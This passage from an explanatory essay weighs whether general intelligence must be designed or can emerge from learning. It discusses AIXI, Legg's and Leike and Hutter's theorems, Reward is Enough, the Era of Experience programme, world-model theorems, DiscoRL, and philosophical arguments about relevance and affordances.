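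*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000) therefore also describes a version that considers only programs up to l bits long and allows each one t steps. This version is computable, but it takes about t × 2^l steps per action. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (Özkural, 2011) considers a similar search for a pattern that takes 400 bits to describe, about as many as 50 characters of text. The search would take around 2⁴⁰⁰ times as long as running the solution, which is impossible in the observable universe.

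Whether AIXI counts as a successful design depends on what a design has to do. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents it as a theoretical solution to the problem of building general intelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still treats universal AI as the endpoint of machine intelligence. But perfect chess can also be specified in one sentence: always choose a move from which you can force the best possible result. This defines the target exactly but gives a programmer very little help in reaching it. AIXI is even further from a working program, since perfect chess needs only a finite amount of computation.

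AIXI is better evidence that people can define an ideal general learner than that they can build one. It also fits position (b) better than (a), because the formula contains no knowledge of any particular world, so all such knowledge has to come from experience. Hutter reports that one approximation of AIXI learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker without being told the rules, but these are very small environments.

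### Legg's result on complexity

AIXI's formula is short, but a general predictor cannot be both that short and computable. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proved this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). In his setting, a predictor receives a sequence one bit at a time and predicts each next bit. It learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data.

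For any computable predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. Running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess produces this sequence. For example, suppose a predictor first guesses 0, then always guesses that the last bit will repeat. The opposite of 0 is 1, so the sequence starts with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. The result is 101010…, a very simple sequence.

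The program that generates this contrary sequence consists of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing its predictions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits, its contrary sequence must have a complexity of more than n bits, because the predictor cannot learn it. The predictor itself must therefore have a complexity of at least about n bits. Legg adds that the same limit applies to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict which actions will earn rewards.

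Legg shows how to build such a predictor with little more than n bits. Most of those bits store the number of programs up to n bits long that produce output forever. The predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until that many have produced enough output, then follows one that matches the sequence so far. It needs the count to determine when to stop waiting for the others.

The complexity therefore has to come from somewhere, but the theorem doesn't imply that it has to come from the environment. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because the n bits must be in the predictor before it sees the sequence. Legg notes that for hard sequences, observation cannot supply the extra information. A programmer could write this information in, evolution could have built it up, or the predictor could have acquired it through earlier training on something else.

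The limit may also matter less in practice than it seems. A simple predictor can learn some sequences of enormous complexity, such as a random string of a billion bits that repeats forever. Legg also proves that a single short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth bit within 2ⁿ steps, which is about 10³⁰ steps for the hundredth bit. The sequences that require complex predictors take so much computation that a physical environment probably never produces them. But the short predictor is also far too slow to use, since it runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. A practical learner needs shortcuts, and Legg's theorem doesn't establish how complex those have to be.

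Another of Legg's results comes closer to an argument for emergence. Beyond a certain complexity, which he puts at around 1,000 bits, no consistent formal system of mathematics can prove that any particular predictor can learn every sequence up to that complexity. He concludes that researchers will have to develop very general predictors mainly by experiment. But the result limits only what can be proved. A designer could still write such a predictor without being able to prove that it works, and one produced by selection would be just as hard to verify.

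### Leike and Hutter's result on bias

Hutter originally described AIXI as "parameterless", with nothing for a designer to adjust. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the universal computer U. The choice of U hardly matters for pure prediction. A program for one universal computer can run on any other with a fixed-length translator, so changing U adds only a limited number of errors.

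Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that AIXI has no such protection. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad choice of U can deter it from the actions that would correct the error. Leike and Hutter take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and choose a U that gives very high weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever deviates, it receives zero reward forever, which they call hell.

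In one version of the construction, the hell environment has about 99% of the weight and the normal environments share the remaining 1%. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and following the policy is worth 0.3. Deviating is worth at most about 0.01, even if it would bring the maximum reward in a normal environment, so AIXI follows the policy. It also never learns that hell doesn't exist, because an agent that follows the policy would observe the same things either way.

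This can make AIXI perform very badly. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the others wrong, AIXI will do the same, which is worse than guessing at random. Leike and Hutter also show that, for a suitable U, doing nothing scores close to the maximum on the Legg–Hutter intelligence scale, which averages an agent's rewards across all computable environments and gives simpler environments more weight. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a choice of U that stops the time-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

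Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" U, so requiring one doesn't yet solve the problem. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard computer still leaves somebody to choose the standard. It also gives little protection, since the bad computer in the 99% example can run any program for the ordinary one with only 7 extra bits.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more. *Thompson sampling*, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions, does this by picking a plausible environment at random and acting for a while as if it were the real one. Leike and Hutter discuss a different exploring agent that approaches optimal behaviour, in a weak sense, whichever U its designer chooses. But it sometimes has to take actions that it predicts will very probably be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this definition of optimality by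 falling into a trap, because even the best possible behaviour earns little reward once the agent is stuck there. Somebody or something also has to choose how much risk to accept for the sake of learning.

Bennett (2025) goes further in *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, arguing that it makes no sense to call software intelligent in isolation, because its behaviour depends on the hardware that runs it and its success depends on the environment. This is a good reason to assess the whole system. But the argument shows only that a learner's bias has to suit its environment, and a designer who knows something about that environment can choose a suitable bias, as the inventors of convolutional networks did.

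### Why the bias need not come from the environment

Designers know which biases work only because they grew up in the same world, as an advocate of emergence might point out. This makes the environment a source of the designer's knowledge, but the designer can still give a machine its bias before the machine has any experience of its own.

The theorems also apply to selection. Goldblum and colleagues suggest treating a person who chooses a model and the model itself as one larger learner. Evolution and an animal can be combined in the same way. If all possible worlds were equally likely, past survival would not predict future survival, and evolution would do no better than chance. Evolution works because the world is regular, and designed learners work for the same reason.

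Other results also leave open whether general intelligence is designed or emerges. One theorem shows that sufficiently general agents must contain a world model, but not that they must have learned it. Another result shows that nobody can infer a person's values from behaviour without making assumptions, but those assumptions could be specified by a designer or emerge from an environment.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

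In December 2025, the AI researcher Yann LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, human intelligence is highly specialised and only looks general to humans. For example, he said people are bad at chess because they can't keep enough possible moves in memory. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* also reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, responded that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

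Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and that such an architecture can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

Taken literally, Hassabis's theoretical claim conflicts with Legg's result that for every computable learner, there is a computable sequence it can never learn to predict, even with unlimited time, memory and data. A Turing machine can run any program it is given, but a learner has to find the right program from data. A weaker version of the claim is consistent with Legg's result, because his short predictor learns every sequence that can be computed within a generous time limit. But that predictor relies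 on an impossibly long search, so it is little evidence of what brains can do.

In February 2026, LeCun and three colleagues developed his side of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They propose that the field aim for *superhuman adaptable intelligence* instead of general intelligence. A system with it could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly the system learns new tasks, and they expect the best systems to be specialists or combinations of specialists.

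They use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that true generality isn't feasible. This argument is weak. The theorem rules out a learner that beats chance on average across all conceivable problems, but hardly anyone needs one. When all problems are equally likely, specialists also average 50% on yes/no questions. Real problems share patterns, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, and one learner may do well on many of them. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorem should play no part in debates about how much bias to build into models.

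Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy that tries to learn infinitely many tasks will have almost none left for each. That follows if it divides the energy equally. It could instead use half on the most important task, a quarter on the next, an eighth on the one after that, and so on. Tasks can also overlap, so a system that learns arithmetic for accounting doesn't have to learn it again for physics.

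Their other arguments are stronger. Planning in arbitrary environments can take an impractical amount of computation, and training on several tasks at once can make a system worse at some of them. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, succeeded through design and training focused on that one problem. These are good reasons to expect a specialist to beat a generalist of the same size at the specialist's own task, but they don't show that a generalist is impossible. Goldblum and colleagues also describe a trend of transformers replacing many kinds of specialised system, which suggests that one kind of learner can handle a wide range of problems.

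Both sides accept that finite systems need some specialisation. They disagree mainly about whether a system that can learn a very wide but limited range of tasks should be called "general". In the everyday sense it should, and humans qualify because they have learned to do many things that evolution never prepared them for.

Superhuman adaptable intelligence still requires a choice of bias. Goldfeder and colleagues exclude useless tasks but leave open what makes a task useful. Somebody has to decide, much as somebody has to choose AIXI's reference machine, and a different decision could change which system counts as the most intelligent. The proposal also combines emergence and design, since Goldfeder and colleagues want systems to learn general knowledge from unlabelled data but want people to engineer how specialists work together.

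## What an environment can teach that a designer leaves out

The mathematical limits on learning don't determine how much of a mind a designer has to write. Some researchers think it is very little. They expect a simple learner in a rich enough environment to acquire perception, memory, planning and language because it needs them. Nobody would have to build these abilities one by one, as the designers of Soar and OpenCog tried to do.

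### Reward is enough

David Silver, who had led the work on DeepMind's Go programs, made a bold version of this claim with Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton in the 2021 paper *Reward is Enough*. They proposed that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as ways for an agent to get more reward from its environment. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) list the abilities the paper covers as knowledge and learning, perception, social intelligence, language, generalisation, imitation and general intelligence.

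One of the paper's examples is a squirrel whose reward is food. To eat through the winter, it has to recognise good nuts, bury them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Pursuing this single reward therefore requires perception, planning, memory and some social intelligence. AI researchers have more often given each ability its own objective, such as recognising objects for perception or predicting the next word for language. According to lecture slides from McGill University, where Precup teaches, this brought great progress in specialised areas, but the pieces have been very hard to put together. The slides describe the 2021 paper as a thought experiment about whether one objective could cover everything.

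The older *reward hypothesis*, which has a similar name, holds that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal. Other slides from McGill University trace it to Sutton in 2004 and Michael Littman in 2017. The hypothesis is about what rewards can express, so someone could accept it and still doubt that pursuing a reward would produce language.

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), objected that the claim is so vague that it is almost meaningless, and that the paper offers no specific evidence but keeps repeating that the abilities we observe are consistent with reward maximisation. An ability can be consistent with reward maximisation without having been learned from rewards. A good memory does get a squirrel more food, but the squirrel may have inherited most of that memory. The paper also gives no guarantee about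 how much experience a learner would need, and an engineer would have little use for an ability that takes a billion years to learn.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that agents can learn a great deal by maximising reward, but they deny that the reward can be a single number. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes, which score as follows for speed and safety:

| Route | Speed | Safety |
|---|---|---|
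| Motorway | 10 | 0 |
| Footpath | 0 | 10 |
| Side streets | 4 | 4 |

Its owner wants some of each, so she prefers the side streets. But no weighted average of the two scores ranks them first, because they always get 4 and the better of the other two routes always gets at least 5. A different single-number reward, equal to the lower of the two scores, would pick the side streets. But no single-number reward can represent some preferences, such as a strict priority where any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed.

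Their point about changing goals is more damaging. If the owner decides next month that only speed matters, a robot that has seen only the combined number has no record of which routes were fast, while one that recorded both scores can switch to the motorway at once. General intelligence includes coping with tasks that nobody prepared for, so this is a weakness of learning from one number.

Animals seem to have separate drives because their needs differ in urgency. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours or days. But Vamplew and colleagues also describe evolution as optimising a single objective, reproductive fitness. A defender of "Reward Is Enough" (2021) could reply that one simple criterion was therefore enough to produce creatures with many drives, given enough time.

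### From reward to experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) turned the general claim into a research programme and divided recent AI into periods. In the first, agents mastered Go, poker and video games in simulators, with closed problems and precise rewards. In the second, language models learned from human writing and became far more general than those agents. Silver and Sutton expect agents in the next period to learn mainly from data they generate by acting.

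In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a model that imitates people can become competent but probably not superhuman in many important fields, because new theorems and technologies aren't in the existing data. Their main example is AlphaProof, the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with software that checks proofs. Sutton makes the same point with a video, described in NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), of a baby producing new knowledge by trying things out with its toys.

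Silver and Sutton want four changes:

- Agents should live in one long stream of experience instead of short conversations, so that they can adapt over months or years.
- They should act through sensors, software and machines as well as through text.
- Their rewards should come from the effects of their actions.
- They should plan by predicting those effects, and not only by imitating human reasoning.

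The change in rewards matters most for the dispute about design. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of answers that nobody has acted on yet. For example, an expert might rate a cake recipe by reading it. Silver and Sutton would prefer to base the reward on whether people who ate the cake found it tasty. An expert's rating limits the agent to ideas the expert can recognise as good, while the taste test can reward a recipe the expert would have rejected.

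Silver and Sutton also concede that agents in simulators, which learned from experience with clear rewards, did not go on to solve open-ended problems, and that human data brought generality instead. The simulators may not have been rich enough, or experience may need a good start from human knowledge, which AlphaProof had. AlphaProof's success doesn't show which explanation is right.

They also admit that maximising one fixed reward doesn't seem to suit an assistant that has to do whatever its user wants. They suggest a second neural network that chooses the reward. If a user asks to get fitter, this network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps into one number. If the user later reports being exhausted, that feedback would adjust the combination.

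Silver has since left DeepMind to found the company Ineffable Intelligence. According to *Era of Experience* (2026), its first funding round was reportedly about one billion dollars. That shows investors' confidence in the idea, but there are no results yet to test it.

### What a general agent must know

Brooks, the roboticist who answered Sutton's essay, had argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model. He thought intelligent behaviour could come from agents that react to the world without representing it internally. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that this can't be true of agents that are good at a wide range of long tasks. Their theorem has three ingredients:

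- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other.
- A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a workshop and then switching on a machine, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of subgoals in the longest sequence is the goal's *depth*, n.
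- A general agent achieves every goal up to depth n with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best possible. This is its *regret bound*. If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

We can use such an agent's choices alone to work out the probability that each action leads to each state. Those probabilities are a world model, because they are enough to simulate the environment.

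The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose pressing a faulty button opens a door with probability 0.7, but a researcher doesn't know this. The researcher can give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can turn left and then press the button ten times, succeeding if the door opens at most k times, or turn right and then press it ten times, succeeding if the door opens more than k times. The agent's first turn shows which alternative it treats as more likely to succeed.

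The researcher tries this with different values of k. When k is 6, the best possible agent turns right, because the chance of more than six openings is 65%. When k is 7, it turns left, because the chance of at most seven openings is 62%. The agent switches at seven out of ten, so the researcher estimates the probability as 0.7. A worse agent gives a less exact estimate. If δ is 0.4, the agent may choose wrongly when k is 7, but it must still choose correctly when k is 6 or 8, so the estimate is either 0.7 or 0.8.

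In general, if p is the true probability, the error is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.075 for goals of depth 101 and a tenth of that, 0.0075, for goals of depth 10,001. An agent with a δ of 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, but even it must contain a fairly accurate model if its goals are long enough. At depth 10,001, its error is at most 0.022.

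Rare events are an exception. If p is 0.001, δ is 0.1 and the depth is 101, the limit on the error is about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the definition while knowing little about rare events.

The theorem does not apply to agents that optimize only for the next step. If such an agent turns left to reach a room immediately, its chance of getting there might be 0.9 by turning left and 0.8 by turning right, or 0.2 and 0.1, because its choice depends only on which chance is higher. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent's choices, if it is of this kind, give no useful information about the size of any particular probability.

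They also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on more data could handle longer goals, and the models recovered from their choices were more accurate. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so the result doesn't seem to require an agent that is reliable at every goal. The environment was tiny, though, and nobody can run this kind of test on every state of the real world.

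### Chance and hidden states

The 2025 theorem covers agents that never act at random and can always see the state of the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, though the bound is looser and δ must be less than 0.5. The limit on δ is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, yet we could learn nothing from its choices.

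Cifuentes also showed that simpler goals are enough. In the door example, two choices can narrow p, the probability that a press opens the door, to a small range. The researcher could first ask the agent to choose between three openings in a row and one press that fails. If the agent prefers the three openings, p³ must be at least 1 − p, so p is at least 0.68. If it also prefers one failure to four openings in a row, p is at most 0.72.

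The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states, whether or not the agent can see them. An agent can act at random until it has pressed the button enough times, and so achieve the goal without knowing it. Only the first decision, between the alternatives, requires knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, and might also fail if the agent had to hurry. So the extension is good evidence that randomness can't replace knowledge, but weaker evidence about agents with realistic goals and limited senses.

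Neither theorem gives a way to build a general agent. Richens and colleagues write that such an agent must have *learned* its model, but the proof uses only the agent's choices and would still apply if a programmer had typed in the probabilities and added a planning program. Because no such agent can do well without a world model, they take the theorem as a reason to build explicit models into agents, but they also suggest that training on a variety of simple tasks could be enough to make one appear. The second suggestion makes emergence more plausible but doesn't show that it is necessary. Both approaches are hard because an agent can be no more general than its knowledge of the world allows.

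### Do different networks learn the same things?

If the environment determines most of what a learner learns, networks with different designs should represent that environment in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that they do, and that their representations are becoming more alike as networks get larger and more capable. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

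In one test, Huh and his colleagues compared image models with language models. For each captioned picture, they looked up which other pictures the image model placed closest to it and which other captions the language model placed closest to its caption. The two lists matched more closely for better language models, even though those models had learned from text. But the highest score was only about 0.16, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the researchers left open whether that counts as strong.

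Evidence from later tests is mixed. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate between the internal representations of different text models without any matching pairs of examples. This would be very hard if the representations had little structure in common. In 2026, however, Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity for purely statistical reasons. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

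So networks probably learn some of the same local structure, such as placing a picture of a lake near a picture of a river. This fits the view that the environment supplies much of a mind's content. Design could still contribute a lot, because most of the networks have similar layouts and learning rules, and many train on similar text and images from the internet.

### Human text and civilisation

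A language model never presses a button or opens a door, but its training text describes many people doing so. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) explains how predicting the next word can teach a model to predict consequences, choose actions and infer causes, depending on what comes before it. If somebody in a story has just sprayed a rusted bolt with oil, predicting the next sentence means predicting an effect. If the story so far is only that the bolt is stuck, the next sentence may be about what to do. If the story starts with the bolt coming loose, the next sentence may explain which action caused this.

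Text is an unusual environment because minds that were already intelligent produced it. Writers have selected what is worth mentioning, named it and explained how it works. A model that learns from text benefits from that work. Its knowledge is emergent, but its success can't show that a learner would get as far in an environment without people. Text also contains a lot about what people want and approve of, which a model may absorb as values.

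François Chollet, the AI researcher who later created the ARC benchmarks, argued in a 2017 essay that human intelligence also depends on this kind of help. He called intelligence situational, meaning that a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He suggested that a human brain in an octopus's body might not even survive. He also argued that most of our intelligence is outside our brains, in civilisation. People can do far more than their ancestors of ten thousand years ago, with much the same brains, because they inherit writing, mathematics, tools and institutions.

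Chollet was arguing that a machine could not rapidly make itself superintelligent by improving its own program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that a machine might do that, replied later the same year. He agreed that a mind needs an environment to learn from, but he pointed out that chimpanzees share the planet with us and have no civilisation. A chimpanzee raised among people still can't become an engineer. The difference must come largely from the brain, and human brains built the civilisation.

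Both arguments can be right, because Chollet's explains why people today can do more than people in the past, and Yudkowsky's explains why people can do more than chimpanzees. Together they suggest that civilisation may supply most of what a general mind knows, but that a learner can only use it if it already has a suitable structure and learning rule from somewhere else.

### DiscoRL

The learning rule might also come from experience. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), a program found a rule by training agents in toy environments. Agents using this rule then learned to play much more complex Atari games reasonably well.

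In DiscoRL, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale. The process works as follows:

1. A population of agents plays many different games. Each agent chooses actions and also outputs some extra numbers, which have no meaning at the start.
2. A second network, the *meta-network*, reads a short stretch of each agent's outputs and rewards. It then gives the agent targets, which are new values for its outputs to move towards. All the agents share this one network, and it serves as their learning rule.
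3. The system measures how well the agents do after a series of such updates.
4. It adjusts the meta-network in the direction that would have made the agents do better, and the process repeats.

The meta-network starts with random connections, so its first targets are worthless. The last step adjusts these connections using a *meta-gradient*, which multiplies two effects. Suppose raising one connection strength by a small amount would have raised a number in an agent by twice as much, and raising that number by a small amount increases the agent's reward by five times as much. Raising the connection strength would then have increased the reward by ten times as much, so the system raises it. The system adjusts every connection this way at once.

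The first full-scale rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari games. A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives its score as 13.86, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. This score is the average for the middle half of the games, leaving out the highest and lowest results. Disco57 beat every published rule that people had designed.

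Disco57 also worked in environments that had played no part in its discovery. Agents learned each new game from scratch using the same learning rule. They beat published methods on a set of games called ProcGen. In NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, they came third on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition without hand-written subtasks. This is better evidence than the Atari score, because a rule that suited only Atari would have failed in these games.

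The extra outputs were also useful. They often rose sharply before a large reward, and they predicted how undecided the agent would be about its future actions. Designers usually train agents to predict their total future reward, but no designer specified what these agents should predict.

Adding the ProcGen games and 30 three-dimensional tasks produced a second rule, Disco103. It did about as well as Disco57 on Atari and better on all the other main benchmarks, and it reached human level in Crafter, a survival game that neither rule had met during discovery. Oh and colleagues conclude that more numerous, varied and complex environments lead to better rules. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because discovering Disco103 also used nearly twice as much computation (2,048 processor cores for 60 hours, compared with 1,024 cores for 64 hours).

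DiscoRL is a serious challenge to the idea that people have to write the learning rule. But the researchers still specified a lot:

- the layout of the agents and of the meta-network;
- which outputs the agents have, including two with conventional meanings;
- how to measure the distance between an output and its target;
- the meta-gradient method, which is a hand-written rule for improving the learning rule;
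- the games and their rewards;
- the standard for a good rule, which is that agents using it earn more reward.

Turing expected something like this when he argued that learning changes lesser rules but not the rules that govern those changes. The strongest results come from games with a fixed set of possible moves, so it is not yet clear how well such rules would work for a robot arm.

### Where the design went

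People chose the environment and the reward in every artificial example here. They selected the 57 Atari games, wrote the proof checker that AlphaProof used and decided which text to give to language models. Even when rewards come from the real world, somebody has to decide what to measure. Zhu notes that designing a reward is itself an engineering problem, since a robot's reward might combine success, time, energy and safety. Silver and Sutton's adaptive reward also needs a person to build the network that chooses the reward and to decide which feedback should correct it. Brooks made the same complaint about earlier learning systems, saying that the human work had only moved elsewhere.

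He was right that the work moved, but the new work requires a different kind of knowledge. A programmer has to know how to stack blocks to write Soar's rules for it, whereas a designer can define a win at Go without knowing how to play well. The DiscoRL researchers did not know what their agents' extra outputs would come to predict, and had to analyse them afterwards. This supports position (b), that a designer can write down a learner and leave the rest to learning. It supports position (c) much less, because people still chose what the learners would be rewarded for.

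The designer's remaining choices also have large effects. Going from 57 environments to 103 changed the resulting learning rule, and training a language model on different text would change what it knows. A designer who can't write down a general mind may still be able to choose an environment that produces one, but would need to know which environments do. Richens and colleagues offer a partial guide by showing that long tasks require a world model, while one-step tasks don't.

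## The argument that relevance cannot be computed

Every artificial learner described so far, from Soar to DiscoRL, is an algorithm, a procedure that a computer can carry out by following exact rules. Some biologists and philosophers hold position (d), that no algorithm will become generally intelligent, however good its environment. A mind has to pick out the few facts that matter from the vast number that don't, and they argue that computation can't do this in general.

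### The frame problem

The argument grew out of a technical difficulty in early AI, the *frame problem*. Researchers wanted programs to use logic to reason about a changing world. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, gives examples of the rules they wrote: pressing a switch changes whether a lamp is lit, and selling the lamp changes who owns it. But these rules don't imply that everything else stays the same. The program needs more rules to infer that selling the lamp doesn't switch it off or turn it blue. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could take nearly 100,000 extra rules, each stating that a certain action doesn't change a certain fact.

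The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes this technical version as more or less solved. Roughly, a program can assume that a fact stays true unless something implies that it has changed. But philosophers took the name for the wider question of how people consider only what is relevant without first considering everything that isn't. Lormand thinks the philosophical objections to AI are only superficially related to the original problem, so solving one may not help with the other.

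Suppose a household robot with 100 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen in its memory has to carry a pan of hot soup to the table. It can't safely check the facts one at a time, because some matter only in combination. A wet patch on the floor is dangerous only if it is on the robot's route, and perhaps only if the robot's wheels are also smooth. But 100 facts form 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, combinations. Checking a billion of them per second would take about 40 trillion years, so the robot has to ignore almost all of them without examining them first.

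Rules of thumb such as "consider only objects near the route" help, but this one would miss a child running in from the hall. The robot therefore also needs a way to determine when to use a different rule, which again requires some sense of what is relevant.

### The many uses of a screwdriver

The psychologist James Gibson introduced the term *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. An affordance depends on the animal as well as the object. Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022), in *Computational models of affordance for robotics*, use the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a rodent can hide behind and an insect can land on.

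Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that general intelligence requires finding new affordances, such as new uses for objects. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and tape it in place. A screwdriver can tighten screws, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Roli and his colleagues call the number of uses indefinite, meaning nobody can list them all in advance. One use also doesn't imply another, so knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight isn't enough to deduce that its corners can crack coconuts. They conclude that an algorithm cannot find truly new uses, and so cannot be generally intelligent, because it can only deduce things from the categories and rules it starts with.

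Roli and Kauffman had gone further in *Emergence of Organisms* (2020), claiming that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or even keep producing the next one. Taken literally, this is wrong for any use that somebody could describe. A simple program could print every text of up to 1,000 characters, and with 30 characters to choose from, there are about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ of these. Nearly all are nonsense, but they include a description of every use that fits in that length, even those nobody has thought of. The hard part is recognising which of the described uses would work and are worth trying.

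A program can find a new use for an object by reasoning from its physical properties, so it doesn't have to derive one use from another. Roli and colleagues accept that a program could work out that an engine block can crack coconuts if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is a list of uses, and the first two would also help the program see that the block can crack walnuts or ice.

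They reply that a robot wouldn't know to look for these properties. If it bumped into the engine block at random, they argue, it couldn't tell that "hard and sharp" matters for opening coconuts and "moves to the left" doesn't. If a solution took several steps, the robot might see no sign of progress until the last one, so it would succeed only by luck.

This is a real difficulty, but a robot can learn about objects before it has a task that involves them. *An Embodied Agent Learning Affordances With Intrinsic Motivations and Solving Extrinsic Tasks* (2019) describes an earlier system that learned what effects its actions had on different objects. When later given a goal, the system searched for a sequence of those actions that would achieve it. People had programmed the actions, though, and *Geometric Affordance Perception* (2020) notes that many such methods covered only a small set of objects.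 These systems are evidence that algorithms can learn affordances, but not that they can learn as wide a range of them as people do.

Algorithms have also found affordances that surprised their designers. Roli and Kauffman mention that simulated evolution can exploit programming errors, for example by producing robots that gain energy when they move backwards. They exclude such cases because the surprise comes from the designer's incomplete knowledge of the simulator, whose rules already implied the result. But a new use for a real screwdriver may also be implied by the laws of physics, so it's unclear why a person's discovery of that use should count if the robot's discovery doesn't.

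### Five steps from relevance to a limit on algorithms

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make a more general argument. They distinguish *small worlds*, such as chess, where all the options and rules are fixed in advance, from the *large world* outside. *Relevance realisation* is their term for picking out what matters in a large world, which turns an ill-defined problem into a well-defined one. Their argument has roughly these steps:

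1. Organisms live in a large world, where most problems are ill-defined.
2. Before an organism can solve an ill-defined problem, it has to pick out what is relevant.
3. An algorithm can work only on a problem that already has a definition.
4. Picking out what is relevant is therefore not algorithmic.
5. It depends instead on an organism having goals of its own, which come from its need to maintain itself.

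They conclude that cognition is not computation, and that no purely algorithmic system will think and act like a human being.

**Organisms face ill-defined problems.** This is hard to dispute, since even a bacterium may find sugar and a toxin in the same place. But a household robot has to deal with the same large world. Jaeger and his colleagues reply that the robot's program operates in a small world by definition, because its symbols and operations are fixed. Yet a bacterium's behaviour is fairly fixed too. They describe it as an evolved automatism with very little flexibility, but still count it as relevance realisation. A programmer could write a simple version of the bacterium's rule for finding sugar in one line: change direction less often while the sugar concentration is rising.

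**Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm must work out which features of a problem matter before it can solve the problem.** They say this leads to an infinite regress, because working out what matters is another problem with its own relevant features, and so on. An organism that worked this way would face the same regress. The bacterium avoids it because natural selection has already favoured bacteria that respond to sugar, so its rule runs without first deciding whether sugar is worth attention. A trained neural network avoids it in a similar way. Training improves the network's answers by changing how much each input affects them, so the network learns what matters and how to solve the problem at the same time.

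The claim that an algorithm needs an already defined problem can mean two things. One is that every program needs a defined form of input and a defined set of operations, which is true. The other is that somebody has to define the categories that matter, which doesn't follow from the first.

Roli and his colleagues unintentionally provide a good example, a riddle that looks like algebra but depends on the shapes of the digits. The solution is to count closed loops, so an 8 counts as two and a 6 as one. A program given only the numerical value of each digit can't detect the loops, but one given a picture of the digits could learn to count them, even if its designer had never thought about loops.

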